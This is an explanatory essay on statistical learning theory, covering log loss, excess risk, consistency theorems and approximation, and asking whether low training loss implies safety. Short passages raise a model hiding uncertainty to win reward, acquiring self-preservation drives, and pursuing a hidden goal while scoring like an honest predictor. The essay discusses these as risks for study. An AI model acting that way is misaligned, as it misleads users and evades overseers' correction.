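# Does a lower training loss make a learned predictor more accurate and safer?

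## What are training loss, its optimum and the quality of a predictor?

A learned predictor is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted, and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text to predict what comes next. The loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction matched what happened. Training repeatedly adjusts the predictor's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs) to reduce the average loss.

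A falling loss usually means a better predictor, and engineers use it as a guide. It is less clear whether a predictor whose loss is close to the lowest possible value must be accurate, make true statements and cause no serious harm to people who rely on it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, answers part of this question exactly, and the rest depends on facts about particular systems. Both parts require some definitions first, because "low loss" and "good predictor" can each mean several things.

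### A rain forecaster

In a hypothetical town, half of the mornings are cloudy and half are clear. Rain follows 80% of the cloudy mornings and 10% of the clear ones. A forecaster looks at the sky and states a probability of rain. Her score is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. A forecast of 100% has a loss of zero if it rains and an infinite loss if it stays dry.

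The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss on fresh examples from the distribution that produced the training data. Here, that is its average loss over an endless run of days in this town. If the forecaster states the true probabilities, her expected loss is 0.500 on cloudy mornings and 0.325 on clear ones, so her population risk is 0.413. She is then the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no function from the sky to a forecast has a lower population risk. This minimum is well above zero because the morning sky does not determine whether it will rain. A predictor's excess risk is its population risk minus this minimum.

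| Forecaster | Says when cloudy | Says when clear | Population risk | Excess risk | Days on which the likelier outcome by her forecast occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the true probabilities | 80% | 10% | 0.413 | 0 | 85% |
| Ignores the sky | 45% | 45% | 0.688 | 0.275 | 55% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.699 | 0.287 | 85% |

The overconfident forecaster favors the correct outcome as often as the ideal forecaster does. Her average log loss is still slightly worse than that of a colleague who forecasts without looking at the sky, because each of her misses has a log loss of 4.61.

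Outside an invented example like this town, nobody can compute these risks, because the true probabilities are unknown. A training procedure has only a finite sample, and it lowers the training loss, which is the average loss on the examples it learns from. Suppose a learner has records of five cloudy mornings and five clear ones, and rain followed every cloudy morning and no clear one. A sample of this size comes out that way about one time in five. A predictor that answers "100%" for cloudy mornings and "0%" for clear ones then has a training loss of zero, while the true probabilities score 0.16 on the same ten mornings. But that predictor's population risk is infinite, and so is its generalisation gap, the difference between population risk and training loss.

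Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and compute the held-out loss, the average loss on those examples. Because the predictor was not fitted to them, this loss is a fair estimate of population risk, at least until someone uses it to choose between models. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a set of held-out losses in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes them as log losses for 13 models on one fixed dataset, which OpenAI took from its own codebase. The estimate holds only for the source of the held-out examples, in this case one company's code, and a model's loss on medical questions could be quite different.

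### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Take one kind of morning, and let p be the true probability of rain and q the probability that the forecaster states. Her expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The curve therefore has a single lowest point, at q = p, and moving the forecast away from p in either direction raises her average loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. They call it merely proper if some other forecast can match the average loss of the true probability but none can do better.

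Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score to Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. They treat scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature reverses the sign, so a scoring rule is effectively a loss function.

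Plausible rules can fail the test. Suppose the town pays the forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 80%, stating q earns her 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) on average, which is highest when q is 100%, so she earns more by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the counterpart of this rule for continuous quantities, the linear score, as an intuitively appealing rule that is improper. Counting how often the outcome she considers likelier occurs is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

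For log loss the penalty for being wrong has an exact form. Write x for what the predictor sees, y for the outcome, p(y|x) for the true conditional probabilities and q(y|x) for the stated ones. Subtracting the risk of the Bayes-optimal predictor from the risk of q gives

excess risk = E[−ln q(y|x)] − E[−ln p(y|x)] = E over x of [ Σ p(y|x) ln( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ],

where E stands for an average over the population and the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The quantity in the last brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the stated probabilities from the true ones, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative. Because ln t is at most t − 1, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of (q − p), which is zero, and equality holds only if q and p agree on every outcome. The argument works for two outcomes or for a hundred thousand, so it covers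 a language model choosing among all the words it knows.

The table confirms this for the forecaster who ignores the sky. Her divergence is 0.258 on cloudy mornings and 0.293 on clear ones, and the average is her excess risk of 0.275.

So a predictor whose log loss approaches the optimum must be approaching the true conditional probabilities, on average over inputs. This is the well-founded part of the hope that a lower loss brings a better predictor, but it has two limits. The average weights each input by how often it occurs, so a large error on a rare kind of input adds very little. The identity also concerns the excess over a floor that nobody can observe. A risk of 0.5 would be good in the invented town, poor where the sky determines the outcome, and impossible where every day is a coin toss. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations,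 which mixes up the predictability of the weather with the skill of the forecaster. Nobody knows the floor for human text, so the claim that a model is "close to the optimum" is a conjecture that no one can check.

### Where the excess comes from

Learning theorists have long split excess risk into approximation error and estimation error. A training procedure searches within a family of functions (the model class), such as all networks of a certain size and design. Approximation error is the excess risk of the best predictor in that family, and it arises when the family does not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor. Estimation error is the excess risk added by minimising the loss on a finite sample instead of the population risk. The overview *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a family that is too simple has a large approximation error and underfits, while one that is too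 rich has a large estimation error and overfits. It also treats the two terms as other names for bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) distinguishes the pairs more carefully, as similar but not the same.

The split assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, which large systems never do. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third term for this in 2007. Optimisation error is the change in population risk that results from stopping short of the minimum. In full, with R for population risk:

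excess risk = [R(best in the family) − R(Bayes-optimal)] + [R(exact minimiser of training loss) − R(best in the family)] + [R(what training returned) − R(exact minimiser of training loss)].

The brackets hold, in order, the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, and Bottou and Bousquet average each over the possible training samples. They argue that because the training loss only approximates the population risk, there is little point in minimising it to many decimal places, and the computing time may be better used on more examples. The paper won the same conference's Test of Time award eleven years later, as announced by Facebook (2018), where Bottou then worked. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), by Bottou, Frank Curtis and Jorge Nocedal, adds that under a fixed budget of computing time, a more exact minimisation may mean using fewer examples or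 a simpler family, and so raise one of the other errors.

The town example shows all three errors. If the family contains only forecasters who ignore the sky and always name the same percentage, the best of them names 45%, and the approximation error is 0.275. If the sample is ten days with rain on six, the training loss is lowest at 60%, which adds an estimation error of 0.046. If the procedure then starts at 50%, moves towards 60% and stops halfway, at 55%, the population risk is 0.026 lower than at 60%, and the total excess risk is 0.295.

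The optimisation error in this case is negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) marks approximation, estimation and optimisation error as all at least zero, but that is right only for the first two. Stopping early can only leave the training loss higher, but the optimisation error compares population risks, and the population risk is lowest for a different predictor. Lowering the training loss further can therefore make a predictor worse even on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

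### How a language model gets its losses

Developers train large language models in stages that use different losses, starting with pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how engineers give a neural network random parameters, feed it a sequence of text, and have it assign probabilities to each next symbol given the ones before. They then compute the loss on the symbols that actually came next and adjust the parameters to make that sequence more probable. The symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is the average log loss per token. With base-two logarithms, this loss is also the number of bits per token that an ideal compression scheme would need to store the text using the model's predictions, so training a better predictor also means training a better compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity,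 the exponential of the log loss, as a common measure of progress across companies.

This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, usually still with log loss but on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The loss here is minus the expected reward, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

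The argument about proper scoring does not apply to this last loss. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer, and one answer has an 80% chance of being correct, a model maximizes its expected reward by always giving that answer and never mentioning the 20% chance that it is wrong. Whether the optimum contains honest probabilities depends on what the grader rewards. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) see a particular danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them.

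A published pretraining loss describes the base model, while the public uses the model produced by later stages of training. For this reason, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity leaves out at least half the picture, and attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to what happened after pretraining.

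### Accurate, calibrated, safe

For log loss, a predictor is accurate when its stated probabilities are close to the true ones, averaged over inputs. Excess risk measures the gap between them. In everyday use, accuracy means the share of questions a system gets right. This is a coarser measure, because the overconfident forecaster and the ideal one get the same share right even though their probabilities differ.

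A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, where the event happens about 40% of the time across all the cases in which a calibrated predictor gives it a probability of 0.4. They stress that a predictor can be calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa. The forecaster who gives a 45% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. One who says 85% on cloudy mornings and 8% on clear ones is off in both cases, yet her excess risk is only 0.006.

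Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs (say, replacing every "85%" with "80%") would lower its expected loss. A predictor can meet this condition even when its loss is far from the optimum, as the 45% forecaster does. Błasiok and colleagues also point out that the predictor with the lowest proper loss in a limited family may be badly calibrated, even if the family contains a perfectly calibrated one.

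Safety means that using the predictor does no serious harm, which depends on more than its forecasts. If the keeper of the town's dam treats a 10% chance as "never", a flood will eventually harm someone even if the forecasts are ideal. An accurate, calibrated answer also does harm if it helps a poisoner. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue separately that their Scientist AI, a design for a predictor with no goals of its own, would be accurate and that it would be safe. Their safety argument covers only dangers that arise from the predictor itself, not misuse or honest mistakes.

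### From a low loss to safe behaviour

The claim under test is a chain of inferences:

low training loss → low population risk → accurate answers where accuracy matters → safe behaviour.

Maier and colleagues use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that a trained model attains the optimum of its objective over the whole population. They argue that this is practically always false, since approximation, estimation and optimisation error never all vanish. Taken literally, that is hard to dispute. But it is a weak result, because even a tiny miss falsifies the assumption, and what matters is how large the errors are and where they occur.

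A low training loss implies a low population risk only if the generalisation gap is small. This requires enough training examples for the flexibility of the family of predictors, and the examples must fairly represent the population. Concluding that the predictor is close to the best possible also requires an estimate of the lowest achievable population risk.

Population risk is an average, so it can be low even if the error is large on the few inputs where people most need a right answer. Accuracy in use also requires inputs that resemble those in training. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and a forecaster from this town would have trouble in the desert. The model also has to predict what people want to know. A base model estimates what a writer would put next, so where most writers repeat a myth, the Bayes-optimal continuation repeats it too. Reinforcement learning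 has a similar problem, because a grader's approval is a stand-in for the truth or usefulness of the answer.

Accurate answers lead to safe behaviour only if people use them harmlessly and the system is only a source of answers. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model which learns to imitate human writing will also acquire human drives such as self-preservation. More generally, a trained model might pursue a goal other than the one its training objective expresses (an inner-objective mismatch), and predict well during training because doing so serves that goal. Its training loss could be identical to that of a predictor with no goals, since the loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples.

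## What do consistency theorems guarantee?

A learning procedure is consistent if the predictors it returns approach the best possible performance as the number of examples grows without limit. Consistency theorems are the oldest justification for inferring a low population risk from a low training loss. Each theorem rests on assumptions that a real training run may not meet.

"As good as possible" can mean two things. Let f_n be the predictor that a procedure returns after n examples, drawn independently from one distribution P, and let R stand for population risk. The procedure is consistent with respect to a family of predictors if, for every ε > 0,

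the probability that R(f_n) − R(best in the family) > ε goes to 0 as n → ∞.

A learner is Bayes-consistent if the same holds with the Bayes-optimal predictor in place of the best one in the family. Matching the best predictor in the family requires only the estimation error to vanish, while Bayes-consistency also requires the approximation error to vanish. *Statistical Learning Theory* adds the word "universally" when the statement is true for every distribution P. The definition doesn't involve the training loss, and it is stated in terms of probability because a learner can always draw a very unrepresentative sample.

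### A vote among neighbours

Until 1977, nobody knew whether any procedure was universally Bayes-consistent, meaning that its error rate converges to the lowest possible one as the data grow, whatever their distribution. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the very simple k-nearest-neighbour rule is. To forecast today's weather, this rule finds the k past mornings whose measurements most resemble today's and predicts their majority outcome. The result holds if k grows without limit as n, the number of past mornings on record, does, while k/n shrinks to zero.

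The shrinking ratio keeps the neighbours close to the case being predicted, and the growing number of neighbours lets their random differences cancel out. Stone did not assume that rain depends smoothly on the measurements. The inputs must be lists of finitely many numbers, because the result can fail in spaces of infinite dimension.

The nearest-neighbour rule is not consistent when k is fixed at 1. Suppose it rains on 90% of mornings whatever the barometer shows. The best possible rule always predicts rain and is wrong 10% of the time. The one-neighbour rule copies the outcome of the most similar past morning, so it errs whenever exactly one of the two mornings is dry. This has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however many past mornings are recorded. The one-neighbour rule makes no errors on the training mornings, because each is its own nearest neighbour, while the consistent rule with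 a large k gets about 10% of them wrong. It therefore has the lower training error but remains less accurate on new mornings.

### Choosing the lowest training loss

Most machine learning methods instead look for the predictor with the lowest training loss in a family, an approach theorists call empirical risk minimisation. This too can fail. *Statistical Learning Theory* gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and −1 below. One predictor stores the training examples, outputs the stored label for any training input, and outputs 1 for everything else. Its training error is zero, the lowest possible, but it is wrong on half of all new inputs however many examples it has stored.

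By the law of large numbers, the average sample loss of a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the sample converges to its population risk. But training picks a predictor because it does well on the sample, and a rich family always contains one that does well by luck. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained predictor's training loss is close to its population risk. That guarantee requires uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between training loss and population risk over all predictors in the family goes to zero as the sample grows.

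Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that empirical risk minimisation is consistent with respect to a family if and only if uniform convergence holds, apart from trivial cases such as a family in which one predictor outperforms all others on every possible example. Uniform convergence does not hold for the family of all functions because it contains the memorisers.

### Near-minimisers

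No training run on a large network finds the exact minimum, so a useful theorem has to cover approximate minimisers. Here θ denotes a predictor's parameters, θ* the parameters with the lowest population risk in the family, θ̂ the parameters training returned, and R_n the training loss. The theorem has two assumptions.

1. Uniform convergence: for any η > 0, enough data bring R_n(θ) within η of R(θ) for every θ at once.
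2. Separation: for any distance ε > 0 there is a gap δ > 0 such that every θ at least ε away from θ* has R(θ) ≥ R(θ*) + δ.

Suppose training stops within s of the lowest training loss. Then

R(θ̂) ≤ R_n(θ̂) + η ≤ R_n(θ*) + s + η ≤ R(θ*) + s + 2η.

The outer two steps use uniform convergence. The middle one holds because the training loss of θ̂ is within s of the minimum, and that of θ* cannot be below the minimum. Once s + 2η is smaller than δ, θ̂ lies within ε of θ*, since any parameter further away has a risk more than s + 2η above that of θ*. If s goes to zero as the data grow, θ̂ converges to θ*.

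Under the first assumption alone, the line of inequalities shows that the population risk is low. The second assumption is needed to conclude anything about which predictor has been found.

Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, wrote a version of this theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two familiar phrases turned out to be too weak. "The optimum is unique" does not guarantee a gap δ, because the risk of distant parameters can get arbitrarily close to the minimum without reaching it. "By the law of large numbers" gives convergence only for each θ separately, not for all θ together. Coretto's theorem has no slack s and assumes that the estimate fits the sample at least as well as θ* does. *Unrestricted conditional maximum likelihood estimation for a Fréchet regression model* (2026) contains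 a related theorem that allows a vanishing slack and several optimal parameters. When there are several, the estimate approaches the set of them but may not settle on one.

Swapping two units in the same layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. So a network never has a single best set of parameters, and the theorem can apply to networks only if "distance" means distance between predictions.

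### Maximum likelihood

The classical case of the theorem is maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. This is the same as minimising the average log loss on the sample. Abraham Wald proved its consistency in 1949. Modern versions, as Coretto lists them, require four things:

- the parameter set is compact (for ordinary lists of numbers, closed and bounded);
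- some function with a finite average lies above the log-likelihood at every parameter value;
- the log-likelihood is upper semicontinuous, so it never jumps downwards as the parameters approach a limit;
- different parameters give different distributions.

The true distribution must also belong to the family. If it does not, the estimator can still converge to the best approximation within the family, but not to the true distribution.

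Chafaï and Concordet (2006), in *On the strong consistency of asymptotic M-estimators*, point out that Wald did not need the likelihood to be differentiable. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) reduces the proof to one inequality. Maximum likelihood is consistent if the true parameters give a higher log-likelihood on average than the best-fitting parameters outside a small ball around them, even when those parameters are chosen separately for each observation. Wald's conditions serve to establish this inequality.

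Familiar models can break the conditions, as the normal distribution with unknown mean and variance does. Its parameter set is unbounded, and the log-likelihood of a single observation has no upper limit, because a curve centred on that observation gives it an ever higher density as the variance shrinks to zero. The maximum likelihood estimates are still consistent here. They are the sample mean and variance, and Coretto proves directly that these converge.

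Minimising training loss does harm predictions when the model is an equal mixture of two normal curves. Suppose one curve is centred on a single observation and made ever narrower, while the other covers the rest of the data. The training loss then falls towards minus infinity, because log loss for continuous quantities uses densities, which can exceed one. The resulting model predicts that half of all future observations will be almost identical to that single past observation.

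### A flat valley

A second hypothetical town shows what can happen when the separation assumption fails. The morning sky there has infinitely many possible shades. Shade 1 appears on half of mornings, shade 2 on a quarter, shade 3 on an eighth, and so on. Rain follows 90% of mornings with an odd-numbered shade and 10% of mornings with an even-numbered one. Forecaster 0 knows all these frequencies. For each k from 1 upwards, there is also a forecaster k, who mistakes 90% for 10%, or 10% for 90%, on shade k and is right about all the other shades.

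Forecaster 0 alone has the lowest population risk, but the excess risk of forecaster k is only 1.76/2^k, which for forecaster 20 is less than two millionths. A learner who accepts any forecaster whose risk is within a thousandth of the minimum may choose forecaster 11 or any later one, and each of these is wrong by 80 percentage points about some shade. Minimising the training loss exactly does not single out forecaster 0 either. A finite sample contains finitely many shades, so every forecaster whose odd belief concerns an unseen shade has the same training loss as forecaster 0.

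Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one measures distance. Forecaster 20 is very close to forecaster 0 when distance is the average squared difference between stated and true probabilities. For log loss with two outcomes, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that excess risk is always at least twice that average, so separation in this sense needs no extra assumption. A forecaster can be far from the truth with almost no excess risk only if one measures distance at a particular shade.

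In the extreme case, a shade that never occurs adds nothing to population risk, whatever the forecast. A consistency theorem concerns the average over P, so it does not constrain the predictor's behaviour on inputs with zero probability under P. Even with infinite data and a perfect optimiser, the answer to a question unlike anything in the training distribution would depend on the design of the family and the training procedure.

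### The Bayesian versions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the process that generates the data. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. To make a forecast, it averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than choosing one predictor. Consistency here means that the posterior concentrates on ever smaller neighbourhoods of the truth.

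Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under weak conditions, the posterior is consistent with probability 1 if the truth is itself drawn at random from the prior. As stated in Miller's (2018) *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, the theorem requires that the data be independent draws from one distribution, that different hypotheses imply different distributions, and that a technical measurability condition hold. The proof uses the fact that the posterior average of any quantity with a finite average is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present one, and that such a sequence converges. An infinite sample determines the distribution it came from, and therefore the true hypothesis, so the sequence must converge to the quantity's true value.

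The theorem covers only truths "drawn at random from the prior", so it allows failure on any set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability zero. For example, a prior with all its weight on one hypothesis satisfies the theorem but gives the wrong answer whenever another hypothesis is true. Miller replies that this is a poor choice of prior, and that in models with finitely many parameters a sensible one confines failure to a negligible set. But the theorem doesn't show whether a particular truth lies in that set, and in models with infinitely many parameters the set can be very large. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) also gives an example where Doob's conclusion fails for data that are independent but do not all come from the same distribution.

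Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that with finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, a posterior is consistent as long as the prior does not exclude the truth. With infinitely many outcomes, this condition is not enough. In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior for an unknown distribution on the positive whole numbers. The prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, which was geometric, but the posterior became certain of a different geometric distribution. Such failures are typical in a topological sense, because the pairs of prior and truth that give consistency form a negligible set.

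Bayesians answered that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that people had proposed. In one example, a scientist measures an unknown quantity with errors that are symmetric around zero. She doesn't know the distribution of the errors, so she gives it a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centered on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For certain error distributions with three peaks, her estimate does not converge to the true value, although the mean and median of the same data do. In large samples, her estimate is close to one wrong value about half the time, and close to another, equally far on the other side of the true value, the other half.

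Lorraine Schwartz published a condition in 1965 that avoids much of this problem. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must give positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, and there must be statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from distant alternatives. A Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood contains the hypotheses whose expected log loss is within some small amount of the truth's. The prior must therefore include enough hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the truth, and hypotheses that resemble it only in some weaker sense do not count. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) attributes failures of the Diaconis-Freedman type to priors that do not meet this requirement.

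### Solomonoff's bound

A stronger result is available if the prior gives positive probability to the truth itself, and its proof takes only a few lines. Let w be the prior weight of the true process. The Bayesian learner's probability for any sequence of outcomes is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least w times the true process's probability for that sequence. Taking logarithms, the learner's total log loss on any sequence exceeds the true process's by at most ln(1/w), no matter how long the sequence is. The expected excess is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences at each step, and by Pinsker's inequality each of these is at least twice the squared error. For outcomes of two kinds, with p_t the true probability at step t and q_t the learner's, this gives

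Σ E[(q_t − p_t)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where the sum runs over all steps to infinity.

With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, the right-hand side is 3.45. Each forecast that is off by ten percentage points or more adds at least 0.01 to the left-hand side, so on average at most 345 such forecasts can ever occur. The data need not be independent, and each observation can depend on all the earlier ones.

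Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to the largest class of hypotheses he could define, all processes that a computer program can simulate. Each process gets a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The bound on total squared error is then proportional to K, and is about 3,500 for a process whose shortest program has 10,000 bits.

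The guarantee assumes that the true process is in the class. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this as the only restriction on the choice of hypotheses. If the hypotheses form a continuum, no single one has positive prior probability, and the total error may grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the average error per step still vanishes. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and neither is K, so nobody can work out the predictor's best bound for a given process, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

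Any actual system is therefore an approximation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the guarantee still holds if a predictor's total expected log loss, averaged over the prior, is within η bits of the ideal Bayesian learner's. They treat language models as approximate Bayesian learners trained on text from many sources. For a source with prior weight w, the total squared error can grow by an amount proportional to η/w, and they prove that this bound can't be improved in general.

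The construction is another flat valley, where very different predictors have almost the same average loss. The ideal learner gives some opening passage a probability of one in a million, but one particular source always begins with it. The construction replaces the 10,000 predictions after this passage with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the passage occurs, so the average loss summed over all steps rises by at most 0.01 bits. But for the source that always begins this way, the predictor is useless for 10,000 steps.

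However, the extra squared error averaged over all sources, weighted by their priors, is at most 0.69η. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do so well on aggregate benchmarks yet can fail badly in rare settings. This is plausible, but the theorem proves only that such failures are compatible with a low loss, and does not show how often training produces them.

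### How long is "eventually"?

Stone's theorem guarantees that the neighbour rule's error converges to the optimum as the sample grows, but it doesn't bound how large a sample is needed to get close. Luc Devroye proved that no theorem this general could provide such a bound. For any learning procedure, and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or lower and shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution under which the procedure's expected error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at every sample size. This distribution has a Bayes risk of zero, which means that a perfect predictor exists.

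Proofs of such results spread the inputs over infinitely many cells and give each cell its own arbitrary label. If the probabilities of the cells fall off slowly enough, a sizeable share of the population lies in cells the learner has not yet seen, where it can only guess. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) proves a similar result for certain restricted families, even when the data contain no noise and the family fits them perfectly. For any target rate, some such distribution keeps the expected error above one fortieth of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

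The no-free-lunch theorems concern a fixed number of examples. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves one for 2m equally likely inputs. For any learning procedure, some labelling of the inputs gives an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10, even though a perfect predictor exists. The proof for m examples starts from the fact that the learner sees at most half of the inputs. If coin flips decide the labels, the learner is wrong on average on half of the inputs it hasn't seen, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4, and some labelling must be at least as bad as that average.

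This is compatible with Stone's theorem, under which the neighbour rule is consistent for each distribution as the data grow. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the amount of data first, and the distribution on which the learner does badly is chosen afterwards. With enough examples from those 2m inputs, even a memoriser would get everything right.

A better-known version, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concerns averages. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states roughly that, for each level of error, every learning algorithm suffers that error in equally many possible situations. This makes all algorithms equally good only if all situations are equally probable, which amounts to assuming that labels are set by coin flips and that the past carries no information about the future. Anyone who expects to learn from experience rejects this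 assumption. The result does imply that a guarantee for a finite sample must rest on some assumption about the world or the family of predictors.

*Statistical Learning Theory* attributes the problem to the approximation error, which is one part of the excess risk. The other part, the estimation error, shrinks at a known rate whatever the distribution, provided the family of predictors is suitably limited. The approximation error has no such rate, because nobody can tell in advance how large a family must be to contain a predictor close to the truth.

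According to the same overview, the standard theory assumes that examples are independent and come from a distribution that does not change. Chemists who choose by hand which compounds to test for a new drug violate this assumption, and so do companies that train language models on selected web pages, many of which quote one another. Weak dependence between examples affects the guarantees only slightly. But if the examples satisfy only the much looser condition of stationary ergodicity, roughly that long-run averages exist and are stable, no procedure is universally consistent.

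### More data, more computing, a larger model

The phrase "in the limit" can refer to three different limits, and people who discuss the future of AI often run them together.

| What grows without limit | What stays fixed | What the predictor approaches | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Family, with exact minimisation | Best predictor in the family | Approximation |
| Computing time | Data and family | At best, the lowest training loss in the family | Approximation and estimation |
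| Size of the model | Data, with exact minimisation | A perfect fit to the sample, often | Estimation |

The first row, which assumes uniform convergence, is the only one that describes consistency with respect to a family. More computation on the same data can at best reach the exact minimiser of the training loss, which may be a memoriser. A larger model can have a smaller approximation error, but it can also overfit more on the same data.

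Reaching the Bayes-optimal predictor requires the data and the model to grow together, at the right relative speed. A theorem in *Statistical Learning Theory* gives a precise condition for yes-or-no predictors. The richness of a family is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If d is the VC dimension of the family used with n examples, exact minimisation is Bayes-consistent provided that d × ln(n)/n and the approximation error both go to zero. A dimension that grows like the square root of n is slow enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the dimension grows in proportion to n.

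These theorems assume that we have the minimiser, or something near it. In practice the parameters come from gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. There is no general proof that gradient descent gets close to the minimum for deep networks. Even when it drives the training loss to zero, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis theorem gives no guarantee if the family also contains memorisers, because uniform convergence then fails. The minimiser that gradient descent tends to reach may still be good, but showing this would need a separate argument.

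Li and Teng's result for finite samples keeps the sources of error apart. For a predictor trained on m sequences of length n, they bound the expected extra squared error, averaged over sources, by

representation error + optimisation error + C n e^(−cm).

The first term is the approximation error, and the second is how far the training loss is above its minimum. More data shrinks only the third term, which falls exponentially. This is consistent with Devroye's theorem because the constants C and c depend on the distribution and can be arbitrarily unfavourable. For log loss itself, the expected excess can be infinite at every sample size, because the learned predictor may give zero probability to an event that has not yet occurred in the data.

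The sequence length n is separate from all three limits. Solomonoff's bound concerns a single infinite sequence. For a language model, this would mean reading an ever longer text at the time of use, with no further training. Li and Teng's finite-sample guarantee covers only sequences as long as those in training, and they leave longer ones as an open problem.

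## What if the model cannot represent the best predictor, or training stops short of it?

The theorems in the last section guarantee convergence to the Bayes-optimal predictor only if the family of predictors grows with the data and training gets close to the minimum loss. In practice, a developer trains one network of a fixed size and stops when the budget runs out. Some approximation and optimisation error therefore remains in every model in use, and it matters how large these errors are and which predictions they make worse.

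### What a large enough network can represent

Optimism about approximation error usually rests on the universal approximation theorems. The best-known version concerns a network with one hidden layer of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a sigmoidal function σ, which goes from 0 to 1 as its argument increases. The output is a weighted sum of the nodes:

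G(x) = Σ α_j σ(w_j · x + b_j).

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved that for any continuous function on the unit cube and any ε > 0, some finite weighted sum of sigmoid units stays within ε of the function everywhere in the cube. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem the same year, and later theorems cover deeper networks and other kinds of node.

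The reason this works is easy to see with a single input. A node with a very large weight produces almost a step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow block, and enough blocks of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve, like the bars of a bar chart.

A large enough network can make the approximation error as small as one likes. But Cybenko's theorem allows any number of nodes and weights of any size, and it gives no estimate of how many nodes a particular function needs. It shows that good weights exist, but not that training on a finite sample will find them. It also covers only inputs in the cube, and two networks that agree closely there can differ by any amount outside it.

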